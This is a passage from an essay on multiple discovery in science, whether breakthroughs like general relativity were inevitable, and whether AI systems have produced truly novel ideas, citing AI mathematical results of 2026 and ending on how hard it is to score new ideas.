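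Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found evidence of such differences. They selected 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an earlier paper, in the sense that later researchers tended to cite the new one without the old one. They counted papers that had displaced the same predecessor as a multiple discovery. A few predecessors had far more successors than expected under a Poisson distribution. They found the same long tail in three other datasets, including Merton's. This conflicts with the good Poisson fit that Simonton reported. Differences in difficulty, or in how many people work on each problem, would produce such a tail.

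Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but their method is too loose to establish this, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. They argue that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling could have replaced James Watson and Francis Crick as the discoverers of the structure of DNA. Franklin was certainly close, but her paper with Gosling didn't include the pairing of bases, which suggests how DNA copies itself. Watson and Crick had also used her data, so the two teams weren't independent.

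Their other example is a true multiple discovery. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no mechanical procedure can settle every mathematical question. Church used an abstract notation for functions, and Turing described an imaginary machine. Turing's account of a mechanical procedure convinced the logician Kurt Gödel, but Church's had not. The theorem would have been proved without Turing, but computer science might have developed differently without his machine.

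### Looking for singletons

In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, the forum user johnswentworth (2024) asked for discoveries that nobody else had been close to making. He suggested Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information, special relativity, penicillin and Louis Pasteur's germ theory of disease. One reader objected that it is hard to confirm that only one person was going to make a discovery, because news of a famous discovery reaches potential rivals before they can make it themselves. The reader proposed looking for lost results that people recognised as major advances when they turned up decades later. Évariste Galois's work on equations comes close. Galois died in 1832, a journal published the work 14 years later, and nobody seems to have found his main ideas in the meantime.

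Isolated societies offer another test. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jakob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence useful for adding up powers, although Japan had very little contact with European mathematics. By contrast, one contributor to the forum discussion quoted a historian's claim that people discovered the Earth was round only once, in Greece in the fourth century BC. The idea gained influence in China about two thousand years later, through translations of Western texts.

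Shorter periods of isolation had similar effects. Clancy describes how the First World War split scientists into two camps, which cited each other's papers 85% less and worked on increasingly different topics. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems. So a discovery that somebody would have made eventually can still take a very long time, even when excellent people are looking for it.

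### Special relativity

Special relativity was on the original list of possible singletons, but another contributor quoted Einstein's opinion that it was ripe for discovery in 1905, and the history mostly supports that opinion.

In the late nineteenth century, physicists thought that light was a wave in an invisible medium called the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it in 1887 and found no effect. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of travel, which would hide the effect. He went on to develop equations that relate the measurements of an observer at rest in the ether to those of an observer moving at speed v:

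x′ = γ(x − vt)

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here x is position, t is time and c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, γ is 1.25, so a moving rod is 80% of its normal length and a moving clock takes 1.25 seconds to count one second. These are also the equations of special relativity, but Lorentz regarded t′ as a mathematical convenience, while Einstein took it to be the time for the moving observer.

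The French mathematician Henri Poincaré came closer. Nielsen (2026), a pioneer of quantum computing, writes in *How science actually progresses* that Poincaré seems to have understood both of Einstein's starting points: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and those observers all measure the same speed of light. Yet in 1909 Poincaré still thought that a physical process squeezed moving objects. Nielsen guesses that Poincaré knew too much to give up the old picture. Einstein derived the equations from the two principles alone, without an ether.

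Djajadikerta notes in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that Lorentz's theory initially explained the data about as well as Einstein's, but that Einstein's proved more fruitful and led to E = mc². Around 1940, physicists measured how many muons, short-lived particles created high in the atmosphere, reach the ground. Far more arrive than would if time passed normally for them.

The equations existed before Einstein's paper, and somebody else would probably have given them his interpretation within a decade or so. Without him, physicists might have kept the ether longer and been slower to see what else followed from the theory. Wolf saw special relativity as an example of daring to ask a question that went against everything people had learned. But Poincaré had already asked what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time, and Einstein's contribution was to accept the answer.

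### General relativity

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a much better candidate for a singleton. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which special relativity doesn't allow, so several physicists realised they needed a new theory. In 1907 Einstein noticed that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small enough region, and by 1912 he had concluded that gravity must be a curvature of space and time. His friend Marcel Grossmann told him that mathematicians had already developed the geometry he needed. The two published a version of the theory in 1913, but its equations were wrong, and Einstein took two more years to correct them.

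His most serious rival was the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, who from 1912 developed a theory that describes gravity with one number at each point, where general relativity needs ten. Nordström's theory was simpler and agreed with special relativity, and Einstein took it seriously enough to help improve it. However, it implied that the Sun doesn't bend light, and it predicted a shift in Mercury's orbit in the wrong direction. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Newton's theory didn't fully explain that orbit, so they would have had some reason to doubt Nordström's. But without Einstein's prediction, they would have had little reason to look for bent light during the eclipse of 1919.

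The mathematician David Hilbert got closer to the final equations. In the summer of 1915, Einstein lectured on his unfinished theory at Göttingen, where Hilbert worked. Hilbert began to look for the equations too and presented his version on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the correct ones. Historians still argue about how complete Hilbert's version was, because the surviving printer's proofs differ from the published paper and part of a page is missing. Even if Hilbert found the equations first, he had started from Einstein's idea that gravity is curvature. A contributor to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* argues that Nordström and Hilbert came close only because they were following Einstein's work. Another contributor treated general relativity as a multiple discovery, but that is true only of the equations, if at all.

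This history supports Wolf's view that asking the question is the hard part. Einstein took eight years to get from the falling person to the final equations, but Hilbert came close to solving the problem less than five months after Einstein explained it. Hilbert was one of the greatest mathematicians of his time, so his speed doesn't mean the problem was easy, but he had shown no sign of starting on it without Einstein.

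Physicists would probably have found general relativity eventually without Einstein. In the early 1960s, Richard Feynman showed how to reach Einstein's equations from quantum theory by treating gravity as a force carried by a particle. But he knew which equations he was looking for, so we can't conclude that physicists who didn't know them would have found them by then. Still, a delay of several decades seems plausible. Physicists might also have first developed the theory as one about a force, and noticed only later that they could describe it as curved space and time.

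### When a leading scientist dies

Most scientific progress is less dramatic than relativity. The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset claimed that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre". The rival view, known as the Newton hypothesis, is that great scientists build mainly on the work of other great scientists. In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested Ortega's claim by examining whose work physicists cited. They found that physicists mostly cited a small elite, and suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

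Citations leave out much of what less famous scientists contribute, such as instruments and failed attempts that save others time. The Newton hypothesis could also be true even if every scientist were replaceable. If a few hundred people do nearly all the important work in physics, each of them may still have several colleagues who could have done the same work.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied how the premature and unexpected deaths of 112 leading academics affected their collaborators. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover.

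When eminent life scientists died, other researchers made up for the drop in their collaborators' output. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined the deaths of 452 such scientists who were still active. They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, then compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive, leaving out the stars' own papers. After a death, collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would predict, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, though this increase could be due to chance.

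The additional papers were often important. Among scientists who had never worked with the star, the number of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. Most of the growth came from people who had previously done little or no work in the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues think these outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the subfield's leader. The stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals.

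An established leader is therefore replaceable, at least in the life sciences, and may even hold a field back. But the studies don't show whether anyone else would have made the discoveries that first made these people leaders. Half of the 452 scientists were over 61 when they died. If Einstein had died at 61, physics would already have had general relativity for 25 years. The newcomers also mostly worked on their subfields' existing topics and didn't radically disrupt them, so their work isn't evidence that someone would have replaced a scientist like Darwin.

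### How far numbers could take AI

If most discoveries are within reach of many scientists, Amodei's "country of geniuses" may not need geniuses. A very large number of competent AI researchers could make those discoveries sooner, without any of them being an outlier in ability. The Poisson model gives a rough idea of how much more effort would help, if we assume that the average number of successes grows in proportion to effort:

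| Average successes with today's effort | Chance that somebody succeeds | With 10 times the effort | With 100 times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Ten times the effort would make moderately difficult discoveries much more likely, and science contains a great many of these. Even a hundred times the effort would usually fail to produce the hardest ones. To make those, an AI would need a much better chance on each attempt, so it would have to be an outlier in whatever ability the discovery requires. Nobody knows how difficult general relativity was by this measure, but nobody else arrived at it independently, which suggests that it was one of the harder ones.

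The table also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of a model share its blind spots. If the model can't conceive of an idea, its average for that idea is zero, however many copies are run. American and Soviet mathematicians, by contrast, found different things partly because they had different teachers and worked on different problems. AI may already be narrowing research that people direct. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers which found that scientists who used AI published more, but as a group studied a range of topics about 5% narrower. A company that wanted AI to make unlikely discoveries might therefore do better with a hundred differently trained models than with a million copies of the best one.

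## What a truly novel idea is, and whether AI has had one

Many people doubt that AI can have new ideas, but they don't agree on what would count as one. A proof can be new in the sense that it surprises every expert, or in the much stronger sense that it changes what mathematicians study.

### Kinds of novelty

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A child who notices that consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 always add up to a square (1 + 3 + 5 = 9) has had the first kind of idea, although the ancient Greeks already knew this. Boden thought psychologists should care most about this kind, because the child may have thought as creatively as the Greeks did. But when an AI has been trained on much of what people have written, it is hard to tell whether such an idea is new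 to it or remembered. An idea that is new to history is better evidence of creativity, because the AI can't have copied it from its training data.

Boden also described three ways of reaching a new idea. You can combine familiar ideas, as physicists did when they compared the atom to the solar system. You can explore what an existing set of rules allows, as a chemist does by making another compound of a known type. Or you can transform the rules, so that people can think things they couldn't think before. August Kekulé did this in 1865 when he proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, since chemists had until then pictured carbon atoms in open chains.

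The historian Thomas Kuhn made a similar distinction for whole sciences in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In what he called normal science, researchers solve puzzles using shared concepts and standards. A paradigm shift changes the basic concepts and standards. Normal science can still be brilliant. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unknown planet had to be, and astronomers found Neptune about one degree away. Mercury's orbit was also irregular, and he used the same reasoning to predict a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and physicists could explain Mercury's orbit only after Einstein had replaced Newton's concept of gravity.

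Wolf treats asking a new question and starting a paradigm shift as nearly the same thing, but either can happen without the other. Pierre de Fermat asked his question about sums of powers in the seventeenth century without changing the concepts of arithmetic. Galois answered an old question, about which equations can be solved by a formula with roots, and in doing so created a new branch of algebra. An AI that only answered other people's questions could therefore still transform a science.

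Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics by what is new about them:

| Category | What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution or capability | Antennas, transistors | Predicting protein shapes and weather |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Higgs mechanism | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
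| C | A mathematical framework | Calculus, field theory | ? |

The question mark is theirs. They also think AI has moved away from category C. Human physics progressed from predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, to laws such as Kepler's and then to theories based on principles. Early AI programs searched for explicit equations, but the best-known recent ones, such as AlphaFold for proteins, make excellent predictions without producing any equation a physicist could examine. Physicists can learn what to change when a theory with explicit assumptions fails, but engineers can only retrain a program that has no such assumptions.

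Shalyt and colleagues attribute this trend to what people have chosen to build, so it is not evidence about what AI could do. The empty cell is weak evidence too, because AI models have been capable of serious research for only about a year. If physicists came up with a new framework every 20 years on average, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none in any given year. The categories also overlap. General relativity belongs in C and Karl Schwarzschild's solution of its equations belongs in A, yet that solution led physicists to black holes.

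### Zahavy's argument that language models can't leap

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives a reason to expect the cell to stay empty. Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, where he helped develop the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, so he doesn't doubt that AI can reason. His argument starts from a diagram that Einstein drew for his friend Maurice Solovine, in which a scientist leaps from experience to axioms, deduces consequences from them, and compares these with experience.

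Zahavy describes the steps with three terms from the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, as when an astronomer calculates an eclipse. Induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction proposes something that would explain a surprising fact, as when you see a wet street in the morning and conclude that it rained overnight. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

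1. General relativity needed new axioms, above all the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable.
2. Induction could not have supplied them, because the data gave physicists almost no reason to want a new theory.
3. Deduction could not have supplied them, because axioms are what deduction starts from.
4. Einstein found them by abduction, which he managed by imagining what a falling person would feel.
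5. Language models can do induction and deduction, but they have no physical experience to imagine with.

Therefore a language model could not have invented general relativity.

For the second premise, Zahavy points out that experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion that all objects fall at the same rate, and that astronomers attributed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit to a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. A program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to reduce. It might have favored an extra planet over curved space, because curved space made the theory more complicated before making it simpler. But Zahavy thinks a model that started with Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the final equations. It might even have caught the mistake of 1913, when Einstein and Grossmann rejected a nearly correct equation because they wrongly thought it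 disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity.

The third premise is sound, but the second leaves out the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity, which gave physicists a reason to want a new theory even without new data. Zahavy agrees that an AI could have spotted this contradiction, much as it spots a bug in a program, but he doubts it could have chosen the right way to resolve it.

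Einstein's route to general relativity was not the only one, which is a problem for the fourth premise. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two earlier replies to Zahavy. The first is that Feynman derived Einstein's equations from quantum theory without using a falling observer. The second is that some abductions consist in recognising that two things are the same, and a good diagram or equation may be enough for that. In Newton's physics, an object's mass determines both how strongly gravity pulls it and how strongly it resists acceleration, so mass cancels out of the equation for how it falls. Someone could notice this on paper and ask why.

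Balani and Panda add the example of Planck, who introduced his packets of energy without imagining any bodily experience. They are right about that, but wrong to say that he was reacting to a prediction of infinite energy and had no data to work from. He found his formula in October 1900 by fitting new measurements of infrared radiation, and then looked for an explanation. The prediction of infinite energy was named the ultraviolet catastrophe only in 1911.

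Their own theory is that a system abandons a rule only when being wrong physically harms it, which they think never happens to a language model with fixed weights. But models do abandon approaches that fail. In August 2026, Scientific American reported that Claude gave up on 650 ideas before finding one that improved a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

Zahavy's fifth premise is the one that most needs evidence, but he gives it the least support. He cites 2024 studies in which models struggled with arithmetic, and those studies are badly out of date. He also says that the ARC puzzles test the second half of an abductive leap, the search for an explanation, because they give too few examples for induction. By that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models can now do that half. For the first half, imagining the situation, he recommends training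 AI in simulated worlds where it can act. However, a language model can already write and run a physics simulation, and Einstein could learn about falling from books without falling off a roof himself.

He limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so a mathematical proof can't refute it directly. But he also says mathematics needs the same kind of leap, made in an abstract landscape instead of a physical one. If language models make such leaps in mathematics, the claim that their design rules out such leaps becomes harder to defend.

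### Whether people do anything more than recombine

Sceptics often say that AI only recombines what people have written. One answer is that people do the same. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that imagination can only join, rearrange, enlarge or shrink what the senses supply. His example was a golden mountain, which we imagine by combining gold and a mountain. General relativity combined the relativity of motion, the old observation that everything falls at the same rate, and a geometry Bernhard Riemann developed in the 1850s.

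Recombining known ideas also takes judgment, because nearly all combinations are worthless. Ten thousand ideas make about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Poincaré thought that mathematical invention consisted largely of choosing the few useful combinations, and if he was right, a great scientist's talent is mostly the ability to choose them.

The mathematician Roman Sauer described an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to the hundreds of results that OpenAI published on 6 October. Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a curved space with a different kind of object from the study of long-run averages. He found that the AI had used this trick, along with two papers based on it, to solve two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. He also repeated a common saying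 among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and keeps reusing them.

The recombination view can become impossible to refute. Every novel recombines the letters of the alphabet, and every proof recombines a few axioms. If any idea counts as a recombination once somebody has found its ingredients, the view predicts nothing. Zahavy's view has the opposite weakness, because whenever an AI succeeds, a sceptic can say that the problem didn't need a leap.

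To test these two views against each other, experts could first rank a set of discoveries by how far each lay from the ideas available at the time, and mark those they think needed a new basic concept. Researchers could then measure how often AI makes each discovery when given only the earlier material. If novelty is recombination, success should fall gradually with distance, and more computing should help everywhere. If new basic concepts require a separate ability that the models lack, success should drop to nearly zero at the marked discoveries, however much computing the models get. Nobody has done this on a useful scale, partly because it is hard to keep the answers out of the training data.

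### Move 37 and CRISPR

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but AlphaGo won the game. The program estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. Wolf regards move 37 as an excellent student's answer to a question set by the rules of Go. He says the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent Go.

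In Boden's terms, move 37 was exploration, because it was new to history, or nearly so, and didn't change the rules of Go. It is also a counterexample to Wolf's claim in Fortune (2025) that models try to predict the most likely thing, whereas discovery needs the most interesting thing. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, but then learned by playing against itself and chose moves for their chance of winning. The language models that now prove theorems have also had training that rewards success instead of imitation.

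Inventing a game is a strange test of genius, because a computer program passed a version of it in 2007, and nobody thinks the program was a genius like Einstein. The program, Cameron Browne's Ludi, combined the rules of existing games, played the new games against itself, and scored them on qualities such as how long the outcome stayed in doubt. One of its inventions, Yavalath, went on sale. Players win by getting four pieces in a row but lose if they get three in a row first. But Wolf specified that the new game should be more compelling than existing ones, so his test is about the value of the invention. Go probably took many players and generations to reach its present form.

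Wolf also calls the use of CRISPR for gene editing a paradigm shift, but it wasn't one in Kuhn's sense. Biologists kept their concepts of genes and DNA and gained a far better tool, which puts CRISPR in Shalyt and colleagues' category A. It isn't a clear case of problem-finding either, because biologists already wanted to edit genes and had done so for years with proteins they had to redesign for every target. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier recognised that a mechanism from one part of biology could solve a known problem in another. This was an extremely valuable combination, in Boden's sense of the word. If such a combination is enough to make a discovery great, AI wouldn't need to transform any rules to make a great discovery.

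### What AI proved in 2026

AI's mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence on whether AI has had a novel idea under all these definitions. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites this as a significant contribution that an AI made autonomously. In July, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to this 1939 conjecture, if a polynomial formula turns one set of coordinates into another and stretches volume equally everywhere, another polynomial formula can always reverse it. This is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

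OpenAI's results of 6 October included a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n data points, and most computer scientists believed this was the best possible. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects no practical use for the new algorithm any time soon. It replaces log n with log n raised to a power just below 1, which on a million data points would save far less than one step. In November, OpenAI proved that the minimum number of steps in the standard model of such calculations is about n times the square root of log n. On 18 October, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central conjectures in every dimension. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

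In the **unit distance problem**, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. Each point well inside it has 4 neighbours at a distance of 1 but 12 at a distance of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those 12 neighbours are one unit away. Larger grids allow more neighbours at one unit, but the number per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

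The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. OpenAI's model replaced them with more elaborate number systems, in which many more differences have a length of exactly 1, and projected pieces of these systems onto the plane. Work that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964 implies that suitable systems exist. With them, the number of neighbours does grow like a fixed power of n. Number theorists had known the underlying ideas for about sixty years, but nobody before the model had applied them to Erdős's question.

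The Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this would give the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement about equations in finite number systems when Sergei Stepanov found a simple way to do it in 1969. To limit the number of solutions, he built a polynomial with a zero at every solution and made each zero count several times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each one counts 50 times, there can be at most 20 solutions.

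To show that a zero counts several times, you differentiate the polynomial, but nobody knew how to do anything similar with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, an established operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. They applied a chain of lifts, using each one to count the zeros once more. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for prime powers up to X, so 100 lifts for numbers up to 10,000. Mathematicians had never used chains nearly that long.

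Alpöge chose the problem, found the simpler case that suggested the approach, and led Claude to the right setting. He says Claude then far outpaced him. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. So the proof combined a great many existing ideas with at least one step that astonished the expert working on it.

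It can be impossible to say which ideas came from the AI. Epoch AI credits a model with solving an open problem only if the core ideas were unambiguously the model's own. It withheld credit in one case because an author said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and the AI reasoning. The AI's contribution is easier to identify in the unit distance disproof than in the Riemann proof, though the Riemann hypothesis was the far more famous problem.

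### How broad the record is

Counts across many open problems help show whether AI's successes are limited to a few famous problems that happened to suit it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) used a shorter list from Wikipedia and counted about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none involving AI, and 13 in 2026, all involving it. Both counts select problems by how well known they are, which is only a rough guide to how new the ideas in their solutions are.

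djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might take more searching than insight. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that counterexamples were also about a fifth (78 of 372) of the results in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. Each result took an average of roughly three hours of ordinary computing, so the results did not come from an enormous search.

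The Riemann hypothesis is also a good answer to the charge that AI picks easy problems, because people had named it as a test decades in advance. Yudkowsky makes this point in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

Where AI has worked with an existing method, progress has looked more ordinary. An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have a limit. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* reported that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The searches relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so in Boden's terms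 this is exploration. Three records in four months is fast, but a new record is a different kind of achievement from a new method, which the same technology also produced that autumn.

### How mathematicians interpret the results

An amateur used AI to solve an Erdős problem about 60 years old, with a method that seemed completely new for problems of its kind. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao said that the people who had tried it "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". On this deflating account, the problem was not very deep, and AI solved it because it didn't share the experts' habits. But solving a problem that way is close to what Wolf asked for when he said that science needs someone who sees what everyone else has missed.

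David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks proving theorems was never the most creative part of mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) uses his own career as evidence. His second-best theorem was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework to express it. He never submitted the paper on this theorem to a journal. He later made his reputation by using one of its definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. He describes himself in that later role as a "social parasite" on his earlier self, the better mathematician who wrote the definitions.

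If Bessis is right, the problems that AI solved in 2026 are the kind that win prizes but are a poor measure of mathematical originality. His example is one man's account of his own work, but it fits the history of general relativity, in which Hilbert nearly caught up with Einstein within months once Einstein had supplied the framework. However, mathematicians may also have to invent a framework to prove a hard theorem, as Galois did, so the solutions to such problems may contain new frameworks that nobody has noticed yet.

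In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help. They expect that people will still have to formulate questions and decide which ones matter, although they allow that AI may become better at this too. Their reason is that mathematics exists to expand human understanding as well as to find truths. That is a good argument for keeping mathematicians, but it doesn't show that AI can't choose good questions.

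In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between a "checklist model", in which progress means solving the problems that people have listed as important, and a model in which mathematics is open-ended and its aims keep changing. By the checklist model, 2026 was the best year in the history of mathematics, but nobody can judge it yet by the open-ended one.

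In late October mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London to discuss their response. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that Ben Green, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by saying that a golden age was possible but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Aaronson wrote that he doesn't expect anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem. He also believes that the October papers contain clever new ideas, which mathematicians could use for all sorts of things once they understood them.

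### What AI has not yet been shown to do

AI can do more than repeat or lightly vary what people have written, and it can connect distant subjects. In a March 2025 essay, Wolf wrote that language models had not created new knowledge by linking previously unrelated facts. That was a fair description then, but AI has since done this in the unit distance disproof. Wolf also described the best work in mathematics as finding connections between unrelated fields and founding a new area of research on them. AI has made such connections, but it will take years to learn whether anyone will build a new area on them.

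Wolf's complaint that models can't go against their training data is also too strong. Mathematicians expected both the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture to be true, and computer scientists believed in the n log n limit. The models showed that the experts were wrong all three times. Still, it is easier to doubt a conjecture than an assumption. Everyone knows that a conjecture is unproven, and whoever finds a proof or a disproof can convince everybody. Nobody had asked Copernicus to question whether the Earth stood still, and he had no proof that it moved. His system was not even clearly more accurate than the old one.

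Computers can pose some questions. In the 1980s a program called Graffiti generated conjectures about networks, and mathematicians including Erdős published papers on them. Any AI that writes a long proof also has to come up with many smaller statements to prove along the way. But people posed all five of the famous questions above, and none of these results began with an AI asking a question that changed what a field studied. So Wolf's main claim, that AI has not shown it can find the important problems, still holds. This doesn't show that AI can't find them, because for most of 2026 people used these models to work on problems that were already famous.

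It is also unclear whether AI has produced a new framework. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of code, and nobody has read it all. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two independent checking programs accepted it and that it depends on nearly 1.5 million definitions and statements. Within two days he had produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the guide assumes 13 of the necessary steps without proving them. Some of the proof's definitions could be as useful as the ones Bessis is proud of, or a shorter proof might need none of them. To recognise an important discovery that people can't follow, Shalyt and colleagues suggest measuring how much it simplifies the description of what was already known.

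Physics now has a candidate for the empty cell in their table. Pagel reports that on 25 November the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a quantum theory of gravity, which he had developed over several months of working closely with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Physicists have wanted such a theory for a century, so this question came from people too. Zahavy used gravity to argue that a language model couldn't help to find new axioms, so if the theory is right, he would have to explain how one did.

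## Why novel ideas are hard to score

According to premise 2, benchmarks measure research ability, but the part of that ability that matters most in the argument about Einstein is having important new ideas. Measuring that part means scoring ideas that nobody has had before. People who write an ordinary benchmark question know the answer before the test begins, whereas physicists can't yet say whether Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity is a breakthrough, because they have had it for only ten days. Most of the obstacles make scoring new ideas slow or expensive rather than impossible.

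### Waiting for the answer key

Scientists usually learn how important an idea is from what other people do with it, which can take decades. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured the delay for 22 million papers. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that gets little attention for years and then a great deal. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and added up how far it fell short of the line in between:

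B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs up to the best year. A paper whose citations rise steadily from 0 to 20 over ten years scores 0. A paper with no citations until it gets 20 in its tenth year scores 90. A 1951 physics paper that few people cited before 1994 scores 1,722.

Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and normal papers, and many papers became influential only after more than 50 years. One of the top cases in physics is the 1935 paper on a paradox in quantum theory by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, so even a famous author can't guarantee early attention. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal components, the method behind the general factor, received little attention for more than a century. The method takes a lot of arithmetic when there are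 many variables, so its wide use probably depended on computers. A judge in 1901 would have had to foresee computers to recognize the paper's importance.

Such long delays are unusual. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* cites an estimate that 1.3 in every 10,000 papers are neglected at first and heavily cited later. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) takes Ke and colleagues' results to imply a rate about ten times higher, which is still only roughly one in 1,000. Citations to most papers peak early, so a few years is enough to judge ordinary work.

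Early citations are a worse guide for papers that introduce new topics. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) found that introducing a new topic had no significant effect on a paper's citations over five years. Such papers were cited more only when other researchers took up the topic, which is almost true by definition, since people who take up a topic tend to cite the paper that introduced it.

### One idea in ten thousand

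Suppose one idea in 10,000 is a breakthrough. This was roughly the rate in the industrial research group whose 10,000 casual ideas produced one invention that changed an industry. The chance of finding at least one breakthrough among n ideas is:

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

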